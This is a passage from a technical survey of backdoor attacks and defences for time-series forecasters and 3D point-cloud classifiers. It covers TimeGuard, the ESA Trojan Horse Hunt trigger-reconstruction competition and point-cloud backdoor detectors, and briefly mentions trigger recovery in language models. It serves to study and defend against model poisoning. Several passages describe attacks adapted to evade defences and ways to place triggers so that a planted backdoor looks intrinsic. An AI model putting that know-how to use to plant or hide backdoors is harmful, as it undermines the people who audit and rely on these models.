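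After ten passes on the first trusted entries, TimeGuard enlarges the pool in steps over 90 more passes, until it holds half of the windows in each channel. At each step, it measures every window's distance from the windows it does not yet trust, which include a growing share of poisoned ones. It takes the farthest windows as candidates and admits those with the lowest loss. For example, if the pool should hold 4,000 of 10,000 windows, it may pick the 5,000 farthest and then drop the 1,000 of those with the highest loss. Using loss alone would readmit poisoned windows, because they are no harder to fit than clean ones.

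### How well TimeGuard protects a forecaster

The table compares TimeGuard with PDB, the best of the older defences. All figures are averages over the three forecasters.

| Dataset and attack | Clean error, undefended and with TimeGuard | Error against the target: undefended, PDB, TimeGuard | FDER, PDB | FDER, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, Random | 17.6, 17.9 | 17.8, 54.7, 104.7 | 0.693 | 0.868 |
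| PEMS03, BackTime | 17.6, 18.0 | 14.2, 22.4, 39.3 | 0.639 | 0.808 |
| Weather, Random | 11.2, 10.6 | 15.0, 91.2, 177.6 | 0.841 | 0.942 |
| Weather, BackTime | 10.8, 10.7 | 15.9, 56.4, 66.5 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| ETTm1, Random | 1.14, 1.24 | 1.06, 2.97, 6.48 | 0.766 | 0.881 |
| ETTm1, BackTime | 1.11, 1.27 | 0.81, 1.42, 1.44 | 0.648 | 0.652 |

Lin and colleagues' clean models provide a baseline for the errors against the target, although one of their three forecasters was different. Without a trigger, those models were 35.6 from the target on PEMS03, 94.4 on the weather data and 2.58 on ETTm1. Under the BackTime attack, models defended with TimeGuard were about as far from the target on PEMS03 but closer to it on the other two datasets, which suggests that some of the backdoor survived there.

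Under the random trigger, TimeGuard's forecasts were two to three times as far from the attacker's target as a clean model's, so they cannot have been close to what the same inputs would have produced without a trigger. The trigger probably still distorted the forecasts, but no longer towards the target. This improves the FDER score, but a traffic controller would still act on a wrong forecast. Reporting how far forecasts on triggered inputs are from the true future values, as Du and colleagues did for gaze, would show the size of the error.

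TimeGuard's weakest result was against BackTime on ETTm1, where it led PDB by 0.004 and its clean error was 14% higher than that of the undefended models. On FEDformer it scored 0.582, lower than six of the ten older defences, including plain fine-tuning at 0.687. One possible reason is that an electrical transformer's readings change slowly, so many clean windows also have close neighbours. Unlike TimeGuard, however, those six defences need clean data.

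Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of TimeGuard in turn on PEMS03:

| Version | FDER, Random | FDER, BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.868 | 0.808 |
| Without the backcasting filter | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| Without the neighbour filter at the start | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Without either starting filter | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| Pool enlarged by loss alone | 0.607 | 0.586 |
| Whole windows instead of channels | 0.478 | 0.507 |

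Leaving out both starting filters lowers the score by less than 0.02, although the paper calls them critical. Almost all of the protection comes from judging channels separately and checking distances while the pool grows. Enlarging the pool by loss alone still worked well for SimpleTM, with scores of 0.889 and 0.776, while the other two forecasters stayed between 0.448 and 0.529. Poisoned and clean losses therefore seem harder to tell apart in some forecasters than in others.

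Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long as ordinary training on PEMS03, slightly longer than with PDB, and forecasting afterwards is no slower. The slowdown grows with the number of channels. On a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors, training took 3.5 times as long and the clean error rose by 9%. The average FDER on that dataset was 0.698 for TimeGuard and 0.622 for PDB. On a forecaster built on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, TimeGuard scored 0.899 and PDB 0.847. With every channel of PEMS03 poisoned, TimeGuard scored 0.748 and PDB 0.690.

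TimeGuard's reported success against BadTime is overstated. The paper reports an FDER of 0.847 for TimeGuard on PEMS03, against 0.715 for PDB. But the two methods left almost the same average error against the target, 38.1 and 37.9, and the FDER formula gives only about 0.73 for TimeGuard. The three published scores behind the 0.847 average are identical to those for FreqBack-TSF in another table, so this looks like a copying mistake. The test also differs from BadTime's scenario, in which the attacker runs the training and the customer cannot use TimeGuard.

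### An attacker who knows the filters

Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard against an attacker who knows how it works. They changed BackTime to make its triggers easier for a backcasting model to reconstruct and to penalise poisoned windows that resemble each other.

| Attack on PEMS03 | Error against the target, undefended | With TimeGuard | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 14.2 | 39.3 | 0.808 |
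| BackTime, adapted to TimeGuard | 15.3 | 30.6 | 0.744 |

This attack was almost as effective as the ordinary one on undefended models and somewhat more effective against TimeGuard. TimeGuard still worked better against it than any older defence had against the ordinary attack. An attacker can therefore loosen the clusters at least somewhat without weakening the attack much. Using several triggers, each with its own target pattern, might loosen them further, because every poisoned window would have fewer near-copies.

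An attacker could also delay the pattern. Xiang and colleagues mention TDBA, an attack whose trigger encodes where in the forecast the pattern should appear. TimeGuard's correlation gives almost no weight to values more than a few steps from the boundary, so it would probably miss much of the similarity between windows where the pattern comes late. Long forecasts may cause a related problem. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the forecasts to 36 and 48 steps, TimeGuard became slightly less effective on two of the three forecasters. They suspect that averaging the loss over many steps hides the difference between clean and poisoned windows.

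### Classifying a whole recording

Some time-series models classify a whole recording, for example by identifying a type of activity from motion-sensor readings. This is closer to image classification than forecasting is, with continuous inputs, a short list of classes and, usually, separate samples. In theory, then, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and loss-based filtering should transfer more easily to these classifiers than to forecasters.

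How well image defences work on time-series classifiers depends on the trigger. Xiang and colleagues list seven attacks on these classifiers. One of them, BackTransfer, adds a triangular waveform, which suits a defence that searches for a small, fixed pattern in one place. Such a defence has a harder time with TSBA and TrojanFlow, which generate a different trigger for each recording, and with FreqBack, which shapes its trigger according to the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. TrojanTime does not poison the original training data, so filtering that data cannot stop it. If a recording has many channels and the attacker alters only a few, the change may be diluted in whole-sample statistics, as it is in forecasting.

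E2ABL, a 2024 extension of anti-backdoor learning, was designed for both images and time series. According to Xiang and colleagues, it adds a second output branch to the network that detects possible poisoned samples during training and corrects their labels, and it helps particularly against frequency-based attacks. Labels can be corrected because the right answer is one of a few classes. Correcting a forecaster's training data would instead mean restoring the values that the attacker overwrote, which are no longer in the data.

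## Can the trigger hidden in a forecasting model be reconstructed?

TimeGuard works only for someone who controls the training. A customer who receives a finished forecaster has to examine the model itself, and trigger inversion is the obvious way to do it. In 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA), the Polish company KP Labs and Warsaw University of Technology ran a public competition, the Trojan Horse Hunt, to test how well this works. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 217 teams tried over three months to reconstruct the triggers in 45 forecasting models. The best reconstructions came close to the originals, but the teams had information that a real auditor would lack.

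### Checking a spacecraft's forecaster after an update

Space agencies forecast telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to Earth, to notice faults early and plan power use. Operators have to fine-tune their models regularly because conditions change during a mission, and each update gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned data. An attacker who knows what a particular manoeuvre looks like in the telemetry could use that pattern as the trigger, which would make the model forecast the same event again and again. In the worst case, such forecasts could repeatedly send the spacecraft into safe mode, its emergency state.

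Operators need more than a yes-or-no verdict on the model, because a model may also react strongly to a harmless pattern, such as a new sequence of commands that really changes later readings. Competition entrants therefore had to submit the pattern itself, which an engineer could inspect.

The organisers took three channels from 14 years of one mission's telemetry and averaged the readings over ten-minute steps. They used these data to train N-HiTS, a forecasting network with 12.7 million weights that ESA may put into operation. It reads 400 steps and predicts the next 400, and each window covers almost three days. They then fine-tuned 45 copies on a recent stretch of the data, half of it clean and half with a trigger added every 400 steps. The poisoned half was a thirtieth of the full dataset. They fine-tuned copy 37 on clean data only, as a control without a backdoor.

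Each trigger T consists of 3 × 75 numbers, one for each channel and step, which the attacker adds to the normal readings. Most triggers are zero in one or two of the channels. If f_c is the clean model, f_p a backdoored copy and X an ordinary stretch of telemetry, then

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X)

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

The backdoored model therefore forecasts a copy of the trigger on top of the normal readings. The organisers stopped fine-tuning once this copy was accurate enough, to keep the model close to the clean one. They also discarded triggers that the model did not reproduce at full strength, so the competition contains only backdoors that work well.

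The contestants received the clean telemetry, the clean model, the training code and the 45 suspect models, according to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025). They knew that the triggers were 75 steps long, that the attacker added them to the signal and that the models repeated them. They had also seen one example trigger, a sine wave. They did not know the shapes of the other triggers, the delay before the copy appeared or the details of the poisoning.

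### Scoring a reconstruction

The score compares a reconstruction ŷ with the true trigger y at each of the 225 values:

error = (1 / 225) · Σ min(|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / R, 1)

R is the range of the true trigger, its highest value minus its lowest, calculated after adding an extra zero to the values. Dividing by R puts strong and weak triggers on the same scale, and the limit of 1 stops one extreme value from dominating the result. The extra zero is needed for constant triggers. Trigger 12, for example, is −0.05 throughout, so its own range is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Adding the extra zero makes R 0.05. For the control, the organisers set R to one billionth, so practically any nonzero value counts as a complete miss.

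Suppose the true trigger is a pulse of height 0.05 that lasts ten steps in one channel. A reconstruction with the right timing but a height of 0.04 is wrong by a fifth of the range at ten values, so its error is 10 × 0.2 / 225, or 0.009. A submission of all zeros is wrong by the full range at the same ten values, so its error is 10 × 1 / 225, or 0.044.

An error therefore means little unless it is compared with the error of a blank submission. The final ranking used 30 of the 45 triggers, and a public leaderboard used the other 15 so that teams could check their progress. On the 30 ranking triggers, a blank submission scored 0.173. This is low because 17 of them affect only one channel, so a blank is automatically right about the other two.

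### Neural Cleanse with the size penalty reversed

The organisers supplied a baseline method derived from Neural Cleanse. Let f be the suspect model, δ a candidate trigger and

G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X)

the change in the forecast when someone adds δ to the input. The baseline searches for the δ that minimises

loss(δ) = −1.5 · |G(δ)| + 2 · |X + δ − f(X + δ)| − 0.5 · ‖δ‖

The first term rewards candidates that change the forecast a lot. The second measures the difference between the triggered input and the forecast that follows it, which should be small if the forecast repeats the trigger. The third rewards large triggers, whereas Neural Cleanse penalises them. Without this reward, the search could return a trigger of zero.

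The second term has a weakness that follows from the formula. It can be rewritten as

|(X − f(X)) + (δ − G(δ))|

Only the second bracket concerns the trigger. The first is the ordinary difference between the past three days and the next three, which no choice of δ can remove. The three telemetry channels rise and fall periodically, so this difference may be small, but the search will still distort δ to compensate for it.

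The baseline first adds short spikes to each channel and keeps only the channels where they change the forecast. It then optimises the trigger in each remaining channel separately for 200 rounds and smooths the result. This takes 42 minutes for all 45 models. The baseline recovered some triggers roughly, but its error of 0.150 was only 13% lower than that of a blank submission.

### Why an empty trigger looks perfect

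Ambros Marzetta, who won the competition under the name AmbrosM, compared the response with the trigger. If the model repeats the trigger, G(δ) should equal δ, so one could try to minimise the mismatch ‖G(δ) − δ‖. Unlike the baseline's second term, this mismatch does not include the normal difference between past and future.

But the mismatch has a false optimum at zero. Adding nothing to the input changes nothing in the forecast, so G(0) = 0 and the mismatch is exactly zero in every model, with or without a backdoor. The true trigger scores slightly worse, because no model repeats it perfectly. Marzetta therefore divided the strength of the response by the mismatch:

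loss(δ) = −‖G(δ)‖ / (‖G(δ) − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Three invented candidates illustrate the effect. The second and third both have a size of 0.4.

| Candidate | Response ‖G(δ)‖ | Mismatch ‖G(δ) − δ‖ | Marzetta's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong pattern | 0.05 | 0.39 | −0.17 |
| Nearly correct pattern | 0.38 | 0.03 | −35.9 |

A search that minimised only the mismatch would choose the empty trigger. With Marzetta's loss, the empty trigger is the worst choice because its loss is zero, the highest possible value.

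This loss still has many local minima, so gradient descent needs a good starting point. Marzetta assumed that a person had designed the triggers as simple, conspicuous shapes. The method begins with 35 such shapes, including oscillations, straight lines, steps and square waves. It tries them in different combinations of channels, places each at five positions in the input and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. A local search then tests 16 kinds of small changes, such as stretching, tilting, shifting or smoothing the shape.

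Gradient descent then runs for up to 600 passes and can adjust every value of the candidate trigger separately. This step places the candidate at random positions in many stretches of clean telemetry, so the result does not depend on what the spacecraft was doing at one moment.

### Putting the response back into the input

Since the model repeats its trigger, T is a *fixed point* of G, meaning that G(T) = T. In the next step, which needs no loss function, Marzetta added a candidate trigger to the input, measured the change in the forecast, used that change as the new candidate, and repeated.

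To see when this works, imagine that the candidate already has the right shape and only its strength, a, is unknown. A value of 1 is the true strength. Suppose the model responds with strength

g(a) = a²(3 − 2a)

so that it suppresses weak versions of the trigger and brings stronger ones closer to full strength. The table follows two starting values.

| Round | Start at 0.6 | Start at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
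| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The first climbs to the true trigger and the second falls to the empty one. The iteration has three fixed points, 0, 0.5 and 1. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the error by roughly the slope of g, which is 6a(1 − a). At 0 and 1 the slope is 0, so errors vanish quickly and nearby values converge to these points. At 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so any small deviation grows.

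The method therefore assumes that the iteration converges to the true trigger from nearby starting points, and that the starting candidate is close enough. Marzetta took the strength of the starting shapes from the example in the organisers' competition documents, which helped with the second assumption.

The iteration also finds the pattern that the model repeats exactly, which may differ from the one the attacker used. If the invented model responded at only 95% of the strength given by g, the iteration would settle at 0.94 instead of 1. Marzetta reported that the iteration greatly improved some triggers but that gradient descent was still needed to get closer to the best result. In the last step, the method sets a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

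The runner-up, a team called ESA Sports from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna, used an evolutionary search. It started with 100 candidates made from pulses, sine waves, random noise and zeros, then combined and mutated the best of them over 50 generations. In each generation, the top fifth also received five steps of gradient descent. Most of the 12 terms in the team's loss measured how closely the response matched the trigger. A filter smoothed the final result.

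### How close the teams came

| Submission | Error | Time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.173 | – |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Most-copied public program | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Shotte (third place) | 0.057 | not published |
| ESA Sports (second place) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (first place) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

Marzetta's method had about a quarter of the blank submission's error. It took about 17 minutes per model, roughly as long as DRMGuard takes on a gaze estimator. ESA Sports was nearly as accurate in a twelfth of the time.

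Half of the teams did no better than a blank submission, and only 34% beat the baseline. One contestant raised that share considerably by publishing a program that searched from 33 starting shapes. Several teams reused the program, and only 14 teams improved on it.

All the leading teams whose methods Kotowski and colleagues could examine set a channel to zero if it showed no clear response. This removes whatever the search has spread onto unrelated channels, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues saw in trigger synthesis. But three channels allow only seven combinations, whereas a spacecraft can have hundreds of channels.

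Kotowski and colleagues compared the top three reconstructions in detail for five triggers:

| Trigger | Lowest error by any team | What the top three reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 18: inverted sine wave | 0.004 | All three were accurate |
| 19: random, rapid oscillation | 0.007 | AmbrosM and Shotte were accurate, but ESA Sports lost much of the pattern by smoothing it |
| 20: ripple that swells and fades (a Morlet wavelet) | 0.019 | All three found the shape but placed it slightly off-centre |
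| 31: strong square wave in two channels | 0.043 | AmbrosM rounded the corners, ESA Sports produced something like a sine wave, and Shotte made it much too weak |
| 37: control without a trigger | 0 | All three submitted zeros |

The random oscillation is the most informative case, because nobody could have guessed its shape. Marzetta's search began with simple shapes and still ended close to it, so gradient descent and the iteration can recover details that are missing from the starting shapes. Few other teams managed this. The sine wave result is less informative, since the organisers' example was an ordinary sine wave and the contestants only had to turn it upside down.

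The square wave was the hardest trigger in the competition. Most of Shotte's reconstructions stop at a strength of 0.05, which suits many of the triggers but not this one. ESA Sports' filter removed the wave's sharp edges for the same reason that it blurred the random oscillation. A defender who smooths the reconstruction to remove noise assumes that the trigger is smooth.

### The right shape at the wrong time

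The off-centre ripples have a different cause, which better optimisation cannot fully remove. The ripple is almost zero at both ends of its 75-step window. If a team reconstructs it three steps too late in the window but places the window three steps earlier in the telemetry, the model receives almost the same input as with the true trigger. The backdoor works at different positions, so the team can hardly tell from the model's outputs which version the attacker used.

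Kotowski and colleagues found that the model reacts to slightly shifted ripples in much the same way, so the search has several almost equally good solutions. Fixed-point iteration cannot correct the shift either. If the copy in the forecast moves with the trigger, a shifted trigger also produces an exact copy of itself and is another fixed point.

The error measure penalises such a shift. If a team reconstructs the ten-step pulse from the earlier example perfectly but places it ten steps too late, it misses ten true values and adds ten false ones. Its error is 20 / 225, or 0.089, twice that of a blank submission, even though the pattern would activate the backdoor. The organisers tried to avoid triggers with a short central peak for this reason, but included ten milder cases besides the ripple. Shifting each reconstruction to its best alignment before scoring would have separated timing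 errors from shape errors.

A shifted trigger is just as useful to an auditor as the original. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) likewise treats recovering the malicious behaviour and recovering the planted trigger as separate tasks. In a 2023 competition on language models, contestants knew the harmful texts that a model could produce and had to find the phrases that triggered them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, a run whose phrases scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the right text but only 0.167 for resembling the planted phrases, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

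The forecasting teams probably came much closer to the original triggers because the forecasting models in this competition repeated the trigger in their output. A team could take the trigger's shape from the output, put it back into the input and refine it. A harmful sentence from a language model gives no such clue about the phrase that caused it.

### What a real audit would lack

The contestants' greatest advantage was therefore knowing that the model repeats its trigger. In a BackTime attack, a short wobble in the input makes the model forecast a peak. If an auditor puts that peak back into the input, there is no reason to expect the model to forecast the wobble, so the iteration does not recover the trigger. Marzetta's loss would also be high for the true trigger, because the model's response looks nothing like it.

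An auditor who searches only for strong responses may find patterns that are not the trigger, because a large enough disturbance changes a clean model's forecast too. A better test would look for a pattern that changes the suspect model's forecast much more than the clean model's. The contestants had the clean model, and the organisers had checked that it did not react noticeably to the triggers. However, neither the baseline nor the two best methods include the clean model in their losses. Kotowski and colleagues had also expected teams to compare the weights of the clean and backdoored models, but they do not know whether nobody tried this or it worked too poorly to rank among the top methods.

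Not knowing the trigger's length would be less of an obstacle. An auditor could choose a window that is certainly long enough and expect the values outside the trigger to be zero. But the search would have more values to adjust, and the timing would be more ambiguous, because a 75-step trigger fits into a 150-step window at 76 positions.

The competition provides little evidence about detection because it has only one clean control. A method that reported a backdoor in half of all clean models would have a 50% chance of getting this one right. A blank submission also gets a perfect score on the control, so it is not impressive that 170 teams did. ESA Sports set the trigger to zero by hand after the search repeatedly failed to settle on a solution, and Marzetta stopped refining the candidate. Both were decisions about one particular model. Anyone with the competition materials could fine-tune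 more copies on clean data and measure how often each method finds a trigger that isn't there.

The organisers propose four kinds of harder test for future competitions. Each would remove something that the winning methods depend on:

| Proposed test | Difficulty for the winning methods |
|---|---|
| Backdoors made with BackTime or BadTime | The forecast does not repeat the trigger |
| Several triggers in one model | A search that finds one trigger gives no sign that others remain |
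| Varying delays, or a complex relation between trigger and response | The response no longer lines up with the trigger |
| Many more models, or a strict time limit | At Marzetta's speed, a thousand models would take about 12 days |

Attacks with varying delays, such as TDBA, already exist. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), the trigger depends on the attacker's chosen delay and on the readings just before the trigger, so there is no single pattern to reconstruct.

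Some of these difficulties also arise with other kinds of model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* rates trigger inversion as successful in more than half of the programme's rounds, none of which involved time series. It also warns that inversion can be difficult when several triggers lead to the same target or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. A spacecraft manoeuvre would be a trigger of the second kind. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the engineers would see a familiar pattern and would have to judge whether the model has a good reason to forecast it again.

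No competition appears to have repeated the trigger reconstruction task under harder conditions. The third contest in the same series, announced for April 2026 on ESA's *AI COMPETITION* page, deals with models that find space debris in telescope images. According to EASi's *ai competition* page, the task is to remove the poisoning from these models, not to reconstruct a trigger. TrojanScope is a detector designed for forecasters, but its developers withdrew their paper from the ICLR 2026 conference.

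## How can a backdoor be found in a trained point-cloud classifier?

Searching over only three numbers, the coordinates of one extra point, can expose some backdoors in point-cloud classifiers. By comparison, teams in the Trojan Horse Hunt had to reconstruct 225 numbers for each forecasting model.

A *point cloud* is an unordered set of 3D coordinates. The laser scanner on a self-driving car produces one, for example, and a point-cloud classifier might decide whether it shows a pedestrian or a car. As with photographs, the inputs are continuous and the output is one class from a short list, but the points do not lie on a grid as pixels do.

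### How PointNet reads a set of points

A file can list the points of a chair in any order without changing the chair, so a classifier should give the same answer for every order. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, achieved this in two steps. The same small network h converts each point separately into a list of K features. *Max pooling* then keeps only the largest value of each feature:

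uⱼ = largest hⱼ(x) over all points x

Further layers compute the class scores from u. The maximum does not depend on the order of the points, so neither does the classification. PointNet correctly classified 89.2% of the test objects in ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories.

An invented cloud with three points and two features shows the effect of adding a point:

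| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| Largest value | 5 | 7 |

Point C supplies neither maximum, so deleting it does not change the output. Adding a point with features 3 and 6 doesn't either, but one with features 9 and 2 raises the first maximum from 5 to 9. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima the *critical point set*, which has at most K members. They prove that the output stays the same as long as these points remain and no added point exceeds a maximum. A clean network can therefore give the same answer despite many stray points, but a few points in the right place can change it.

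Neural Cleanse's pixel mask has no counterpart in a point cloud. The 17th point may lie on a chair's leg in one file and on the backrest in another, and the empty space beside the chair, where an attacker might put a trigger, has no entry that a mask could overwrite. A defender can instead search for the position of an added point, using gradients as a guide, but coordinates, unlike pixel values, have no natural limits.

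### A ball beside the pedestrian

*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) presents the first backdoor attack on these models. The trigger is a small cluster of points at a fixed place near the object. An attacker can add the points to the file or have a pedestrian carry a ball where the scanner will record it. The attack has one *source class*. For example, it might aim to make the classifier label pedestrians with the ball as cars, without affecting any other class.

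To choose where to place the ball, the attacker trains a separate PointNet on a small dataset, 1,000 objects in the ModelNet40 experiments. Among the locations where adding one point raises the average probability of the target class by at least 0.02, the attacker looks for the one with the smallest average distance to the source-class clouds. The distance to a cloud is the distance to its nearest point. The threshold is low because a larger increase would require a location far from the object, where the scanning software might treat the ball as a separate object.

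For each ModelNet40 attack, Xiang and colleagues added 15 poisoned clouds to 8,843 clean ones. They used clusters of about 32 points and tested PointNet and two later designs, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The attack success rate was at least 87% in every case and averaged between 93% and 97%, depending on the design and the shape of the cluster. Accuracy on clean clouds fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

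The arrangement of the points within the cluster made little difference, even when it varied randomly from cloud to cloud. The location mattered more. The attack that made the classifier label chairs as toilets had a 94% success rate at the optimised location. The best of 50 random locations at the same average distance from the chairs reached 91%, and some were unreliable.

### One search for each source class

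The same group (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) built a detector on this finding in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*. The detector searches for the location of a single added point and ignores the cluster's shape. The defender needs the trained classifier and a few clean clouds from each class (ten in the experiments), but not the training data or a clean reference model.

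An earlier image detector from the group, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), searches separately for every pair of source and target class, because a trigger may work on only one source class. With K classes this takes K × (K − 1) searches, or 40 × 39 = 1,560 for ModelNet40. Many of these searches would fail on point clouds, because clean classifiers tolerate stray points so well that often no point reasonably close to the objects moves most of them into the target class.

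Xiang and colleagues therefore search once for each source class and accept any wrong answer, which takes only 40 searches. Let g_k be the classifier's score for class k before it converts the scores into probabilities. For source class s, the search minimises

Σ [g_s(X with c) − highest other score] + λ · Σ d(c, X)

where both sums run over the clean clouds X of that class. The bracket is positive while the classifier still recognises the object and negative once another class has a higher score. The second sum, the total distance from the added point c to the clouds, keeps the point close.

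The search adjusts λ as it runs. Whenever the point makes the classifier misclassify at least 90% of the clouds, the algorithm multiplies λ by 1.5, which pulls the point closer. Otherwise it divides λ by 1.5. It takes 3,000 steps from each of ten random starting positions and keeps the closest location that reached 90%. The suspected target is then the wrong class to which the classifier assigns the most clouds.

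With this shortcut, the search may miss the attacker's location and settle on another that lies closer to the objects and also changes their predicted class.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Even in a clean classifier, one point added at a certain location near the objects of some classes can be enough to move most of them into a particular other class. These are intrinsic backdoors, which the TrojAI programme calls natural trojans. Xiang and colleagues think they usually occur between similar classes. For instance, a point just above a flower pot lies where a potted plant has leaves, so it might cause the classifier to label flower pots as plants.

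Planted and intrinsic points both lie close to the source class, so their distance from the source objects cannot distinguish them. Xiang and colleagues use two further clues. First, an intrinsic point probably also lies close to objects of the target class, because it adds something typical of them. Second, an intrinsic point may work in several places, so the best place differs from one flower pot to another, whereas a planted trigger has one place that works for the whole source class.

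To measure this agreement, the detector repeats the search for each clean cloud separately, with the suspected target fixed. This adds 400 searches, but each uses one cloud instead of ten, so the total work only about doubles. The detector then calculates three numbers for each source class:

- r_s is the average distance from the shared location to the source-class clouds.
- r_t is the average distance from the same location to clouds of the suspected target class.
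- w measures how well the individual locations agree with the shared one.

To calculate w, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the shared location and each individual one. The similarity is 1 when both lie in the same direction from the origin, where the objects are centred. The detector averages the similarities within each class and rescales the averages so that the lowest class gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If the averages range from 0.20 to 0.95, a class with an average of 0.875 gets (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.9.

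The combined statistic is

r = w × r_t / r_s

In this invented example, only the planted backdoor has a high r:

| Source class | r_s | r_t | w | 1 / r_s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| With a planted backdoor | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 3.60 |
| With an intrinsic backdoor | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 12.5 | 0.23 |

A defender who used only the distance to the source class would rank the intrinsic backdoor as most suspicious, but the combined statistic ranks it below the ordinary class.

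### How large is too large?

The more classes there are, the larger the largest of their values tends to be. Neural Cleanse does not adjust for this, because it compares every class with the same threshold. If the mask sizes for 40 classes were independent and normally distributed, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one fell at least two standard deviations below the average.

Xiang and colleagues instead ask how often the largest of so many ordinary values would be this large. They fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a long right tail, to the r values of the ordinary classes. They leave out every class with the same suspected target as the largest value, because a trigger planted for one source class often works on a few others too. If J classes drop out, the *order-statistic p-value* is

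p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K − J)

Here G(r_max) is the probability that one ordinary class has a value no higher than the observed maximum. If the remaining classes are independent, raising G(r_max) to the power K − J gives the probability that this is true of all of them.

The detector reports a backdoor when p is below 0.05. If two of the 40 classes are excluded, leaving 38, and an ordinary class has a 1% chance of exceeding the observed maximum, then p = 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 0.32, and the detector reports no backdoor. If the chance is 0.1%, p is about 0.037, and the detector reports one. In theory, the 0.05 threshold flags 5% of clean classifiers, provided that the gamma distribution fits.

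### Nine attacked classifiers and nine clean ones

The test used ModelNet40 and the group's own attack. For every attacked classifier, Xiang and colleagues trained a clean one with the same settings.

| Attack | Design | p, attacked | p, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair to toilet | PointNet | 0.0033 | 0.38 |
| Vase to curtain | PointNet | practically 0 | 0.19 |
| Laptop to chair | PointNet | practically 0 | 0.20 |
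| Night stand to table | PointNet | practically 0 | 0.22 |
| Sofa to monitor | PointNet | 0.054 | 0.27 |
| Cone to lamp | PointNet | 0.00076 | 0.33 |
| Airplane to wardrobe | PointNet | practically 0 | 0.093 |
| Chair to toilet | PointNet++ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.99 |
| Chair to toilet | DGCNN | 0.0019 | 0.18 |

The detector found eight of the nine backdoors, narrowly missing the attack on sofas, and identified the right target for each one it found. It flagged none of the nine clean classifiers. Nine is too few to establish the false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged one clean classifier in five would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of the nine.

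Xiang and colleagues also published p-values for simpler statistics. Applying the 0.05 threshold to them gives these totals:

| Statistic | Attacks detected (of 9) | Clean classifiers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / r_s | 7 | 4 |
| r_t / r_s | 6 | 2 |
| w / r_s | 8 | 4 |
| w × r_t / r_s | 8 | 0 |

Including the distance to the target class removed all four false alarms that w / r_s produced. The detector then missed the sofa attack but caught the one on DGCNN. Including w raised the number of detected attacks from six to eight and removed the other two false alarms. An intrinsic backdoor can also hide a real one, because its high value widens the distribution that the detector treats as ordinary.

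The simpler statistics varied widely between similar models. The seven clean PointNets trained with the same settings had p-values for r_t / r_s ranging from 0.000009 to 0.60. Either the intrinsic backdoors differ between training runs or the search does not find them consistently. In both cases, a clean reference model would not reliably show which intrinsic backdoors to expect in a suspect model.

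The attacks also suited the detector, since the attacker and the defender both looked for a location as close as possible to the source class. None of the nine attacks used a location chosen to be close to the target class as well. An attacker who knows the formula could choose such a location, which would lower r_t and make the planted backdoor look intrinsic.

### What the search cannot cover

The detector needs many classes without a backdoor to compute its p-value. In its attack paper, the group also planted backdoors in classifiers trained on KITTI, a set of laser scans from real streets, divided into vehicles and humans. With two classes, w is always 0 for one and 1 for the other, and after the detector leaves out the larger r, it has only one value for fitting the distribution. It therefore cannot check a classifier like this, where a pedestrian with a ball is the obvious danger.

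A trigger that works on every class causes a similar problem. With 40 classes, the detector would exclude all 39 source classes because they vote for the same target, leaving one value. *STONE* (2025) presents an attack with several target classes. Against this attack, the detector would exclude the classes that vote for one target but treat those that vote for the others as ordinary, which would raise the p-value.

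A search that only adds a point also cannot reproduce three kinds of trigger. *PointBA* (2021) uses a rotation, and *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses local deformations. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) puts the trigger in extra measurements, such as reflection strength.

### Detectors that do not assume an added point

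*MM-BD* (2022), from the same group, describes a detector that makes no assumption about the trigger's form. For each class c, it searches for an input x that maximises the *margin*

g_c(x) − highest other score

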